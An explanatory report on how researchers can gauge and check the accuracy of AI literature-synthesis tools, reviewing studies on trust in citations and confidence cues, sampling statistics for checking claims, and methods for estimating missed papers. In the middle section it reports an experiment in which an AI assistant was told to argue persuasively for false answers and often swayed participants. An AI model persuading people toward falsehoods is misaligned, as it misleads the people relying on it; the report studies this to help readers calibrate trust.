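- The terms may be more standard. Nearly every caffeine study uses the word "caffeine", but a nap study might say "daytime sleep".
- The model may have learned the main caffeine findings in training, in which case its answer could be right even if it read the retrieved papers badly.
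- Her own list probably favours well-known papers, which the tools also tend to find, so the test may overstate coverage.

The further the new topic is from the old one, the weaker the result is as evidence. A good report on caffeine is some evidence that a report on naps will be good, but very little evidence that one on medieval trade will be.

A researcher can partly check an AI tool's coverage of an unfamiliar subject by finding a recent systematic review on a closely related subject and counting how many of its included studies the tool finds. She needs to read only the review's list of studies. But she should check whether the tool cites the review, because it could have copied the list instead of finding the studies itself.

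### From an average to a single claim

Only some of these signals differ from one claim to the next.

| Signal | What it reveals about the tool on average | Can it distinguish between claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | How much its output depends on chance | Partly, because some claims disappear |
| A second tool | Very little if they share an index or model | Mostly when the tools contradict each other |
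| Stated confidence | Little, since it is usually too high | Possibly, but there is little evidence from long reports |
| Published benchmark | A rough starting estimate, often for an older model | No |
| Test on a familiar topic | A better estimate for the current version | Not by itself |

The researcher can also use the familiar topic to learn how much weight to give the other signals. Suppose she runs her caffeine question three times and checks 100 different claims from the reports. Sixty appear in every run, and 54 of those are right. The other 40 appear in only one or two runs, and 26 of those are right. She now has reason to give about 90% confidence to a nap claim that appears in all three runs and about 65% to one that doesn't, instead of the overall 80% to both.

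These numbers are invented, and the real ones could differ between caffeine and naps. She would still discriminate less well than Ben, scoring 0.69 to his 0.75. Six of the 20 wrong claims appeared in all three runs, so she would miss those six if she doubted only the claims that were missing from some runs.

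## Do citations and confidence cues help people trust the right answers?

In most experiments so far, citations and confidence cues haven't helped people trust the right answers. Citations make people trust an AI answer slightly more, whether or not the links are good. Confidence cues change how much people trust an answer and how often they check it, but in an experiment with 192 people they didn't lead to more right answers. People learn which assistants to trust when somebody tells them the correct answers afterwards, but a reader who never opens a source rarely gets that feedback.

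A cue can raise trust without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of a report's correct claims and 50% of its wrong ones. If adding citations raises those figures to 90% and 60%, she trusts the report more but is no better at telling correct claims from wrong ones. An experiment that measures only how much people trust an answer can't show whether a cue improves their judgement.

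### Citations raise trust a little

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

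Ding and colleagues gave some participants relevant citations, found by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, and gave others random citations taken from other people's questions. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the design made this result likely. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). In the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a number in brackets adds about 0.4 points of trust, but weak evidence about how people react to a source they can see is irrelevant.

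Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones. To cause this gap, the few people who looked at the addresses would have had to lower their ratings of answers with random citations by nearly three points. Their average rating for those answers was 7.55, which is much too high for that, so much of the gap was probably a chance difference between the groups.

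People who looked at a citation trusted the answer less. They chose whether to look, so they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Finding a random citation didn't noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger test with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and rated them on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Adding links raised average trust by 0.09 points. When the researchers replaced one valid link with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

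Participants who had links spent about six seconds longer on each answer but showed no sign of noticing the bad links. Everyone spent longest on the first answer, and a bad link there didn't significantly lower trust either.

An answer can also be wrong even when its link works. When asked how to fight inflation, the AI suggested cutting taxes and raising government spending, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article about deflation. A reader who clicked the link would have found a real page that matched part of the answer, and would have caught the mistake only by noticing that the page was about deflation.

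Both experiments found small effects, which suggest that people trust a report slightly more just because it has citations. Neither experiment measured whether people trusted correct answers more than wrong ones.

### Confidence cues can replace checking

Another group in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers with coloured highlighting, orange where the model's confidence was low and green where it was high. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but every highlighted answer had orange, either alone or with green.

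Participants trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less than the two-colour ones. If the two kinds were about equally common, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, and the two colours together left it almost unchanged. People seem to have taken the orange passages as warnings, as the designers of such cues intend. But they spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw no highlighting, so the warnings don't seem to have made them read more closely.

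An experiment can show whether cues improve people's decisions only if the answers are known to be right or wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave eight hard medical questions to 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. Each question came with an AI answer, and four of the eight answers were right and four wrong. Participants could follow the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

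One group saw no confidence cue. A second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw shading on individual words.

| Cue | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
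| Shading on words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Without a cue, people agreed with 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones, so they could already tell them apart to some extent. Shading the words raised both figures by about six points, so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A single score seemed to make them slightly worse at this, though that could be chance.

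The scores for each step instead affected how much people checked the answer. People who saw them clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no cue, and they searched the web less. Another breakdown in the paper gives lower click rates for the same group, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the diagram may have let participants feel they could judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If scores in a literature synthesis had the same effect, a researcher might read "85%" beside a claim and skip a paper she would otherwise have opened.

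The cues in this experiment came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and language models are often confident in wrong answers, so better cues might help more. Some earlier studies had more encouraging results. Li and Aral cite experiments in which highlighting helped programmers find problems in AI-written code and alerted shoppers to potentially misleading product information. Villavicencio and colleagues cite one in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well. But programmers can often see what is wrong with a highlighted line by looking at it, whereas readers of a literature synthesis usually have to open the paper to tell whether a highlighted sentence is wrong.

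### Showing the evidence itself

A tool can instead show the text its answer relies on. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which the model highlights the facts in its input that support its answer. Sixty-three students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct. With the highlights, they took 47 seconds per answer, nearly 25% less time than without them.

Speed is useful only if people still catch the errors. The paper cites earlier work in which good highlights saved time but poor ones made people less accurate, so the benefit depends on whether the tool highlights the right text. The students' problem was also short, so they could easily read the parts that weren't highlighted.

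Showing a researcher one passage from a forty-page paper could save her far more than 16 seconds, but she would depend much more on the tool to choose the right passage. The sentence in which Ferreira reports better recall after a nap would show her that the paper tested recall, which is enough to rule out a mistake like the Brandt citation. But it wouldn't reveal a limit stated elsewhere, such as the one about retired night-shift workers.

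### How people learn which assistant to trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people can do without cues if they use a tool often enough to learn how reliable it is. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

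The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, one version of the advisor was always right and another was always wrong, and some experiments included a third that was right half the time. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

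The table shows how often participants switched on the fifth question when the advisor was an AI assistant.

| Experiment | Learned the correct answers? | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
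| 4 (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, which helps explain why so many people switched. The third experiment was a harder test for the assistant because the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose who got feedback, so differences between the students in two separate experiments can't explain the result.

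With feedback, participants followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. This suggests that without feedback, people had learned nothing after four conversations that helped them decide whether to rely on the assistant. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer bad assistants.

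The 67% also shows a limit of feedback. These participants had good reason to trust their assistant, because it had answered the first four questions correctly. But it got the fifth wrong, and two thirds of them gave up a correct answer to agree with it. Feedback had improved their calibration, since they had learned how reliable the assistant usually was, but it hadn't improved their discrimination, since they still couldn't recognise its first mistake.

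#### Trust starts high

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and their reliance fell only when feedback revealed mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust it at first and gradually rely on it more. In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant. When the advisor disagreed with them on the first question, people switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50%.

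The AI's advantage came partly from its explanations. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct. They switched answers on the fifth question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. A literature synthesis can't answer objections as a chatbot can, but it gives reasons in fluent prose, so its persuasiveness may fall between that of the message and the conversation.

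#### Noticing an error may not be enough

Participants without feedback resisted some false claims. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those whose assistant had been wrong on those four questions followed it just as readily on the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

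Participants' opinions of the assistant didn't always match how often they followed it. In the second experiment, they judged that the accurate assistant was wrong less often than the inaccurate one, but they followed both about equally. In the first, participants with feedback rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong assistant's advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it on the fifth question. Asking researchers whether they trust AI could therefore give a poor picture of how much they rely on it.

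### What this means for a reader who never opens a source

A researcher who reads a synthesis without checking it is in much the same position as the participants who never learned the correct answers. A wrong claim about naps feels the same to her as a right one. After 50 reports she may be used to the tool and feel that it has served her well, but she knows hardly any more about its accuracy than she did after the first. If her trust started too high, the reports won't necessarily lower it.

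She may get some feedback later. A peer reviewer might point out that Brandt never tested recall, or an experiment based on the synthesis might fail. But the reviewer may not check that citation, and an experiment can fail for other reasons. By then the tool may also be running on a different model.

The feedback also has to show whether the cited papers support the claims. If she only glances at their titles, she will mostly find that the papers are on topic, which, as Onweller and colleagues showed, doesn't mean that they support the claims. Even plenty of this feedback would leave her with far too much trust.

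She can also get feedback by testing the tool on a subject she already knows, as in the caffeine test described earlier. This should help her decide how much to trust the tool in general. But like the participants whose reliable assistant was wrong on the fifth question, she could still accept a mistake in the nap report because the tool had done so well on caffeine.

### Would experts do better?

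A specialist would probably do better in her own field than these students did. The researchers chose questions that people find difficult, and participants in a trial run got only 47% right, about what they would get by guessing. A sleep researcher knows far more than that about sleep. She also has a reputation to protect, while the participants earned nothing extra for being right.

The assistant also had instructions to persuade people as effectively as possible, even with false information. A literature tool that gets a paper wrong doesn't argue for its mistake, so a specialist may find the mistake easier to spot. But the lack of argument may also give her no reason to think about the claim at all.

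The experiments offer some evidence that knowledge protects people from being misled. Jones and colleagues combined the results and found that true claims were hardly more persuasive than false ones among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 percentage points more persuasive among those who had been 90% confident. The difference came mostly from people whose original answer was right, because the more confident of them were harder to mislead. But even at 90% confidence, their model predicted that a false argument would persuade about 60% of the people who had been right.

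Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. People who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability got more questions right, but they were no harder for the assistant to persuade. Since only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", this is weak evidence about real experts. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking more were somewhat harder to persuade.

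Li and Aral's results also give a slight reason for optimism. Adding links raised trust less among people with more education, although those people trusted AI answers more in general. But expertise in a particular literature takes much more than a college degree.

Expertise probably helps more in judging whether a claim is true than in judging whether its citation supports it. A participant can check the answer to a probability puzzle by reasoning, but can't work out what Brandt measured in 2018 that way. A sleep researcher might doubt that naps raise recall by 40%, because she knows that effects are rarely so large. But if the synthesis reports a believable 12% and cites the wrong paper, her expertise won't help her much unless she remembers that paper.

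Researchers also use these tools to learn about subjects they don't know well. A sleep specialist who asks for a synthesis on the statistics of missing data may be little better protected against trusting a wrong answer than an educated member of the public.

### What researchers say and what they check

Researchers generally say they don't trust AI summaries of the literature. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who used generative AI in their writing, four in computer science and the others in biology, English and political science. The interviewees complained of invented papers and misattributed findings, and rarely let a model draft a related-work section on its own. One, who described language models as a daily toolkit, said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't."

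The same people put considerable effort into checking. One copied titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the papers existed. Others compared summaries with the original PDFs, or used one tool to find papers and another to verify them. One valued NotebookLM because it links each statement to the place in the paper that supports it. But these habits are self-reported, and people who agree to discuss AI with other researchers may want to appear careful.

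*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing what researchers do. Fifteen researchers, eleven of them doctoral students, thought aloud for 60 to 90 minutes while using Elicit and Research Rabbit, which finds papers by following citations. Seven objected that AI tools sound equally confident whether or not the evidence is clear, which makes it harder to know what to check.

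All 15 relied on cues about the papers. If they knew the author's earlier work and thought well of it, they were more willing to trust a new paper. If they didn't, they looked at the methods, the number of citations, the journal and how relevant the paper seemed.

These cues can help a researcher judge whether a study is likely to be sound, but they give almost no information about whether the tool has described it correctly. If Brandt is a famous sleep scientist, a claim that cites Brandt will look more credible, even though the paper tested only reaction times. One participant had noticed this kind of error when using ChatGPT: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

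Eight of the 15 also verified details by hand, often rechecking the same names, dates and citations. One read the abstract first to make sure the tool hadn't taken anything out of context. Reading the abstract takes only a minute or two and is a better check than confirming the author and year, because it can reveal that a study measured the wrong thing.

Ten participants limited AI to low-stakes tasks, such as getting an overview of a subject, and kept the central judgements for themselves. This can be sensible when a tool's accuracy is hard to measure, because mistakes in a first overview usually do less harm than mistakes in a finished argument. But it works only if the two tasks stay separate, and a researcher may later use a sentence from the overview in her argument, forgetting that she never checked it.

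How often people check sources in experiments depends heavily on the setting. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment asked whatever they liked, and nothing depended on the answers. They looked at the citations for about 10% of the answers that included them. In the medical experiment, participants had to choose an answer, and the links and search box were on the same screen. Those who saw no confidence cue clicked on links in 56% of cases.

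Researchers may check more than either group because their names go on the paper, but people thinking aloud for an observer may also check more than they would alone before a deadline. Neither study of researchers measured what share of the tool's claims participants checked or how many of its mistakes they caught.

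## How many claims must a researcher check, and which ones?

A researcher should check every claim that her argument depends on, plus a random sample of the rest. A few dozen random checks can show whether a report is roughly reliable, but no practical number of random checks can make it safe to skip a claim if getting it wrong would do serious harm.

### When is a check worth the time?

Checking a claim is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong (*p*), multiplied by the loss from an error that nobody notices (*L*), exceeds the cost of the check (*c*):

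*p* × *L* > *c*.

The loss from a mistake and the effort of checking are both easiest to measure in time. Suppose it takes five minutes to open a cited paper and find the relevant passage. If the sleep researcher is designing an experiment around the claim that a 30-minute nap improves recall, a mistake might waste ten hours of her work. She should then check the claim if the chance of an error is above 5/600, or about 0.8%. If she only wants to decide whether a paper is worth reading, a mistake might waste ten minutes, so she should check only if the chance of an error is above 50%.

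A citation from a web-based deep-research tool has perhaps a 20% to 50% chance of not supporting its claim. At those rates, a five-minute check is worthwhile if an unnoticed error would waste more than 10 to 25 minutes. This is probably true of most claims that end up in a published paper.

*L* should include only losses that the check could prevent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which deeper checks take more effort and catch more errors, and a worker who finds an error must spend time redoing the task. Missed errors and time spent on corrections both raise the threshold. If a check catches 80% of errors and each one takes half an hour to correct, the threshold for the ten-hour loss rises from 0.8% to 1.1%, which is still far below the error rate of any tool described here.

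A researcher who can't make every worthwhile check should start with the claims that have the highest expected loss per minute of checking (*p* × *L* / *c*). A claim with a 5% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of ten hours has an expected loss of 30 minutes. One with a 40% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of 20 minutes has an expected loss of 8 minutes. If both take five minutes to check, she should start with the first, even though the second is much more likely to be wrong.

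### What a random sample shows

To estimate a report's error rate, a researcher can number its claims, pick some with a random number generator, and check those. Checking the claims that look doubtful would probably find more errors per hour, but it wouldn't show how common errors are in the rest.

If she checks 30 claims and finds no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. At a rate of 10%, she would get 30 correct claims in a row about 4% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times), which is just unlikely enough to rule out at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after *n* checks without an error, the upper 95% bound is

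1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes 59 checks without an error, or about five hours of work. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which discusses small drug trials with no adverse events, points out that an exact formula also allows other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 gives the 90% bound, which is 7.4% for 30 clean checks.

Samples that contain errors are often less informative than they seem. If three of 20 checked claims are wrong, the best estimate of the report's error rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The report could be more accurate than almost any in the published evaluations, or more than a third of its claims could be wrong.

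#### Short reports need fewer checks

These formulas assume that the sample is a tiny part of a very large collection, which isn't true when a researcher checks 30 of a report's 40 claims. If all 30 are correct, only the ten unchecked claims could be wrong. If the report had three errors, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. If it had two, the sample would miss both about 6% of the time, so the upper bound is two errors in 40, or 5%, instead of nearly 10%.

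| Claims in the report | Clean checks needed to show that at most 5% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 40 | 25 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 200 | 47 |
| Many thousands | 59 |

When a sample contains errors, a common shortcut is to multiply the margin of error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the number of claims in the report and *n* is the number checked. Checking 20 of 40 claims makes the margin of error about 28% smaller than checking 20 claims in a huge report would.

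The correction applies only to conclusions about this report. If she wants to predict how the tool will do on her next question, the 40 claims are themselves a small sample of what it can produce.

#### Errors come in clusters

If five claims cite the same paper, a researcher can save time by checking them all once she has opened it, but the five results aren't independent. They all depend on whether the tool had the full text and interpreted it correctly, so all five may be right, or several may be wrong for the same reason.

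*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) deals with the same problem in a test of whether AI reviewers notice errors planted in papers. A reviewer that catches one planted error is more likely to catch others in the same paper, so treating each error as a separate trial would make the results look too precise. The study therefore drew 5,000 random sets of whole papers, with repeats allowed, and measured how much the score varied between sets.

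The researcher can roughly estimate how many independent checks she has made by dividing the number of checks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims checked per paper and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in claims that cite the same paper. If she checks five claims from each of six papers and the correlation is 0.3, her 30 checks count as about 14 independent ones. If she finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 20% instead of 10%. Within one report, she can avoid this loss of precision by drawing individual claims at random, although she will have to open more papers.

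### Why a clean sample doesn't clear the central claim

Suppose she makes 59 random checks on a very long report, finds no errors, and concludes that at most 5% of its claims are wrong. If the claim behind her experiment was not in the sample, she should still check it, because a 5% chance of error is six times the 0.8% threshold for a ten-hour loss. Getting the bound below that threshold by sampling would take about 360 clean checks, or 30 hours, while checking the claim itself would take five minutes.

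The central claim may also be more likely to be wrong than the average one. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tested models on office work for regulated firms, describes an open-weights model that scored 92.7% across all tasks but only 31.9% on reconciliation, or checking whether financial statements agree. Similarly, a literature tool might be right about who took part in each study but often wrong about the size of the effect, and a sample of mostly simple descriptions would hide this.

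### How reviewers choose citations to check

Peer reviewers face much the same problem with papers written by people. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more, all in human-computer interaction or AI. The reviewers considered citations important, but few checked almost all the citations to work they didn't know.

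Interviewees chose which citations to check mainly by the importance of the claim. They looked at citations that supported the research gap or the comparison with the best existing methods, and often skipped background citations. One estimated that a paper with a hundred citations might have only three to five that matter. In the survey, reviewers checked methods citations more thoroughly and with more effort than background citations.

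The cost rule supports choosing claims this way. But some interviewees also skipped citations when the surrounding argument seemed reasonable, which is weak evidence that the cited paper supports the claim. Fang and colleagues give the example of a 1980 letter which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Authors have often cited it as evidence that opioids aren't addictive, and fewer than 20% of the citing papers mentioned that it covered only hospital patients. The letter was short enough to check quickly, and the error had very serious consequences.

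The survey also suggests that a check may take longer than five minutes. Lack of time was a problem for 87.7% of reviewers, and 63.1% had trouble finding the exact statement in the cited paper. If a check takes 20 minutes, the threshold for a ten-hour loss rises to 3.3%, and a claim that could waste only ten minutes is never worth checking. The survey figures are self-reports from the roughly 3% to 4% of invited authors who completed it, so they may not represent reviewers in general.

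### Testing coverage with known papers

Checking claims can't reveal missing papers. The researcher can estimate how many are missing by listing relevant papers she already knows, running the tool, and counting how many of them it finds. If it finds 14 out of 20, its coverage is probably around 70%, but the 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%.

Librarians use the same test to evaluate database searches and call the result relative recall. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends collecting the papers from several sources other than the databases the search will use, such as earlier reviews, colleagues' suggestions and citation trails. There is no agreed size for the list, and those used to test filters for particular study designs have ranged from 15 to 1,347 papers. A larger list gives a more precise estimate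 but doesn't remove any bias towards well-known papers.

A researcher can get a longer list by combining the studies included in several finished reviews. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes a team that took its list from 16 reviews on diagnosing deep vein thrombosis. A combined list still leaves out any study that all the reviews missed.

*Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* shows the test in practice. The review team listed 30 important articles, and its final search of Web of Science found 25 of them. Of the five it missed, two were in the database but didn't match the search terms, and three weren't in the database. Lagisz and colleagues would leave those three out when judging the search terms, which gives 25/27, or 93%. Someone judging a synthesis should count them as missing, because she won't learn about them either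 way, which gives 25/30, or 83%.

With Scopus and Google Scholar added, the team found 29 of the 30 articles and reported 96.7% comprehensiveness. That figure is probably too high for the literature as a whole, because the team had revised its search terms until they retrieved the listed articles. The sleep researcher would have the same problem if she kept rewording her question until the tool found her 20 nap papers. She would need a second list to test the final wording.

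Even professional reviewers rarely report evaluating their searches. Lagisz and colleagues looked at 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and 100 protocols for Cochrane reviews, and found one mention of a search evaluation in each group.

### Estimating what two searches missed

If she doesn't know enough papers to make a list, she can compare two searches. Suppose one tool finds 40 relevant nap papers, another finds 50, and 25 appear in both. The first tool found half of the second tool's 50 papers. If it also found half of all the relevant papers, there are about 80 in total. Together the tools found 65 different papers (40 + 50 − 25), or about 81% of the total, and missed about 15.

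This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting fish. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and sees what share of the next catch has marks. In a literature search, the researcher should count only papers they have judged relevant, because irrelevant papers that one tool returns will inflate the total.

The estimate of 15 is rough. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend a version that works better for small samples:

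total = (*M* + 1)(*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1,

where *M* and *n* are the numbers found by each search and *m* is the number found by both. This gives a total of 79 nap papers, with a 95% interval of about 67 to 92, so the two tools may have found anywhere from 71% to 97% of them. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, argue that this version often gives too low a number. Their formula for two searches that each aim to find everything is

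missing = (*M* − *m* + 1)(*n* − *m* + 1)/*m*,

which gives about 17 missing papers, with a standard deviation of about 8.

All these formulas assume that the searches are independent and that every paper is equally easy to find. Spoor and colleagues compared a search of the Medline database with a hand search of ten years of the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, looking for clinical trials. They had good reason to assume independence, because the hand search missed trials through human error and Medline missed others because of poor indexing. They estimated that only two of about 160 trials were missed by both searches.

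Two AI tools often miss papers for the same reasons. If another 40 nap papers were behind a paywall that neither tool could get past, the tools would still find 40 and 50 papers with 25 in common, and the estimated total would still be 80. But the true total would be 120, and together the tools would have found only 65 of those papers, or 54%.

The 81% is therefore better treated as an upper limit on coverage. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that overlap gives such a limit as long as a relevant paper found by one searcher is no less likely to be found by the other than one the first missed. Without further assumptions, overlap can't establish a higher minimum coverage than the papers already found guarantee. The condition for the upper limit fails if the tools specialise, for example if one covers medicine and the other psychology. They would then share few papers even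 if together they had found nearly everything, and the formula would predict too many missing papers.

More searches allow more elaborate models, but the estimated number of missing articles then depends on the model. For a review on how to keep bile-duct stents from blocking, described in *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics*, one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

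### Looking through the rejected papers

Some tools let users see which papers they considered and rejected. A researcher can check a random sample of the rejected papers to estimate how many were relevant, without any assumption about independence. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a large review, had a second reader recheck 122 of 591 excluded papers, and seven turned out to be eligible. From this, the review estimates that it kept 98.6% of the eligible papers its searches had returned.

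That figure doesn't include papers the searches never returned, which can be a much bigger problem. In their audit of AI evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor sampled 9,815 papers from a pool of about 133,000 that their search had not returned. They estimate that the search found only about 60% of the relevant papers on the two topics they examined.

Few researchers can screen thousands of papers, and a small sample is often uninformative because relevant papers are rare among those an AI tool rejects. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit rejected roughly 1,800 papers, 34 of them wrongly, so a random sample of 50 would have contained about one wrongly rejected paper. Reading the rejected papers with the highest scores is probably more useful, since one eligible study in that test fell just short of the score Elicit required. Researchers can recover missing papers this way, but they can't estimate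 how many are missing.

### An order for the checks

Here is how the sleep researcher might check a report with 100 claims. As in the earlier example, ten claims are unsupported, and an automated checker flags 14, five of them correctly.

1. **Look up the references.** A free program can check the whole list, and she can look up any failures by hand. The records also reveal some other mistakes. Lau and Golder told Elicit to accept only economic studies of physical activity published since 2015, but nine of the 30 it accepted were older.
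2. **Run an automated checker and read what it flags.** Checkers make many mistakes, so she should treat a flag as a reason to open the paper. The 14 flagged claims take 70 minutes.
3. **Check a random sample of the claims that passed.** This shows how many errors the checker is missing. Twenty claims take 100 minutes. If several are wrong, she should raise her estimate of *p* and check more of the rest.
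4. **Check every claim her argument depends on, whether or not it passed.** If there are five, they take at least 25 minutes, and she should also look for limitations elsewhere in the paper.
5. **Test the coverage**, with known papers or a second search. She needs this before writing that most trials agree or that nobody has studied something.
6. **Record the errors** for the next time she uses the tool.

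Checking the 39 claims takes three and a quarter hours, compared with more than eight for all 100. Around four unsupported claims will probably remain, but none that her argument depends on. If she has only half an hour, she should go straight to the fourth step.

The researcher should keep the results of the random sample separate from her other results. The claims that the checker flagged and those she chose as important are unrepresentative, so including them would distort the estimated error rate.

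It also makes sense to do the checks after any rewriting by AI. Researchers interviewed by Nogueira and colleagues complained that citations can move from one statement to another when a model revises a text. A citation checked before the revision may therefore be attached to a different claim afterwards.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

According to Lau and Golder, Elicit claims to save 16 hours per review. That is enough time for 192 five-minute checks, so checking every citation in a report with 200 of them would use up the whole saving. The more selective approach above would preserve most of it.

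Comparisons of working time can also make tools look better than they are. In the test by Bencze and colleagues, ChatGPT took 19 minutes, including validation, while the two reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. But someone who needed the papers that ChatGPT missed would still have had to do much of the manual search.

More accurate tools won't necessarily reduce the work of checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that people are especially likely to miss errors when errors are rare, so verifying very accurate output can take more effort. Using a tool more can also cancel out its gains in accuracy. If a new version makes half as many mistakes per claim, but the researcher uses three times as many of its claims, she will end up with 50% more mistakes.

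### When a paper can't be opened

Restricted access was a problem for 40.4% of the reviewers in Fang and colleagues' survey. Dementia Researcher's guide *Using AI for a Literature Review, Without Fake References* (2026) tells readers to leave out any paper they can't open.

This is good advice for any claim that matters to the argument, once she has tried the usual ways to get a copy. Another paper she can open may support the same point. The abstract may confirm something simple, such as that Brandt measured reaction times, but it is less useful for a claim about harms or the exact size of an effect. If nothing else supports the claim, she can drop it or rewrite the passage to work without it.

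For private notes, the rule is probably too strict. Since she can't check the claim, she has to compare its expected loss with its value to her. If it has a 20% chance of being wrong and an error would waste ten hours, the expected loss is two hours, and few unverified claims are worth that much. If an error would waste only ten minutes, the expected loss is two minutes, and she could reasonably keep the claim as long as she marks it as unchecked.

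If a researcher can't open the papers cited by some claims in her random sample, she should report the error rate as a range rather than replace those claims with ones that are easier to check. The tool may also have had only the abstracts of those papers, so claims that cite them could be wrong more often. If she samples 30 claims, can't open the papers for six, and finds one error among the other 24, the error rate in the sample is between 1/30 (3%) and 7/30 (23%).

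### Learning from the errors

People learn little about a tool's reliability without feedback, as the experiments on trust showed, and a record of checks provides that feedback. For each check, the researcher can note the date, the tool and its settings, the topic, the kind of claim, and whether the cited paper supported the claim. It also helps to note whether the tool had the full text and whether an automated checker had flagged the claim.

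Twenty random checks on each of ten reports would give her 200 results. If ten are errors, the estimated rate is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 9%, or somewhat wider if the errors cluster in a few reports. This is much more informative than three errors in 20. The results may also show that error rates differ between kinds of claims. If the tool gets study designs wrong 1% of the time and effect sizes 15% of the time, a five-minute check is worthwhile for a study design only when an error would waste more than about eight hours, and for an effect size when it would waste more than 33 minutes.

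Patterns in a small record can easily be due to chance, so a researcher should test any new rule on results she didn't use to create it. *The Checking Problem* does this by choosing a confidence threshold on half of the cases and applying it to the other half. A threshold chosen by someone who already knew the errors in all the cases would look better than any a real reviewer could achieve.

Even 200 checks are too few to test whether a tool's confidence scores are well calibrated. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that testing calibration gets harder as errors become rarer. Halving the error rate roughly quadruples the checks a researcher needs to detect miscalibration about as large as the error rate. An exam of 14,042 questions, of which a model got about 16% wrong, could measure the model's accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points but its calibration only to within about 2.8.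 The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no signal from the models can replace checks against known answers.

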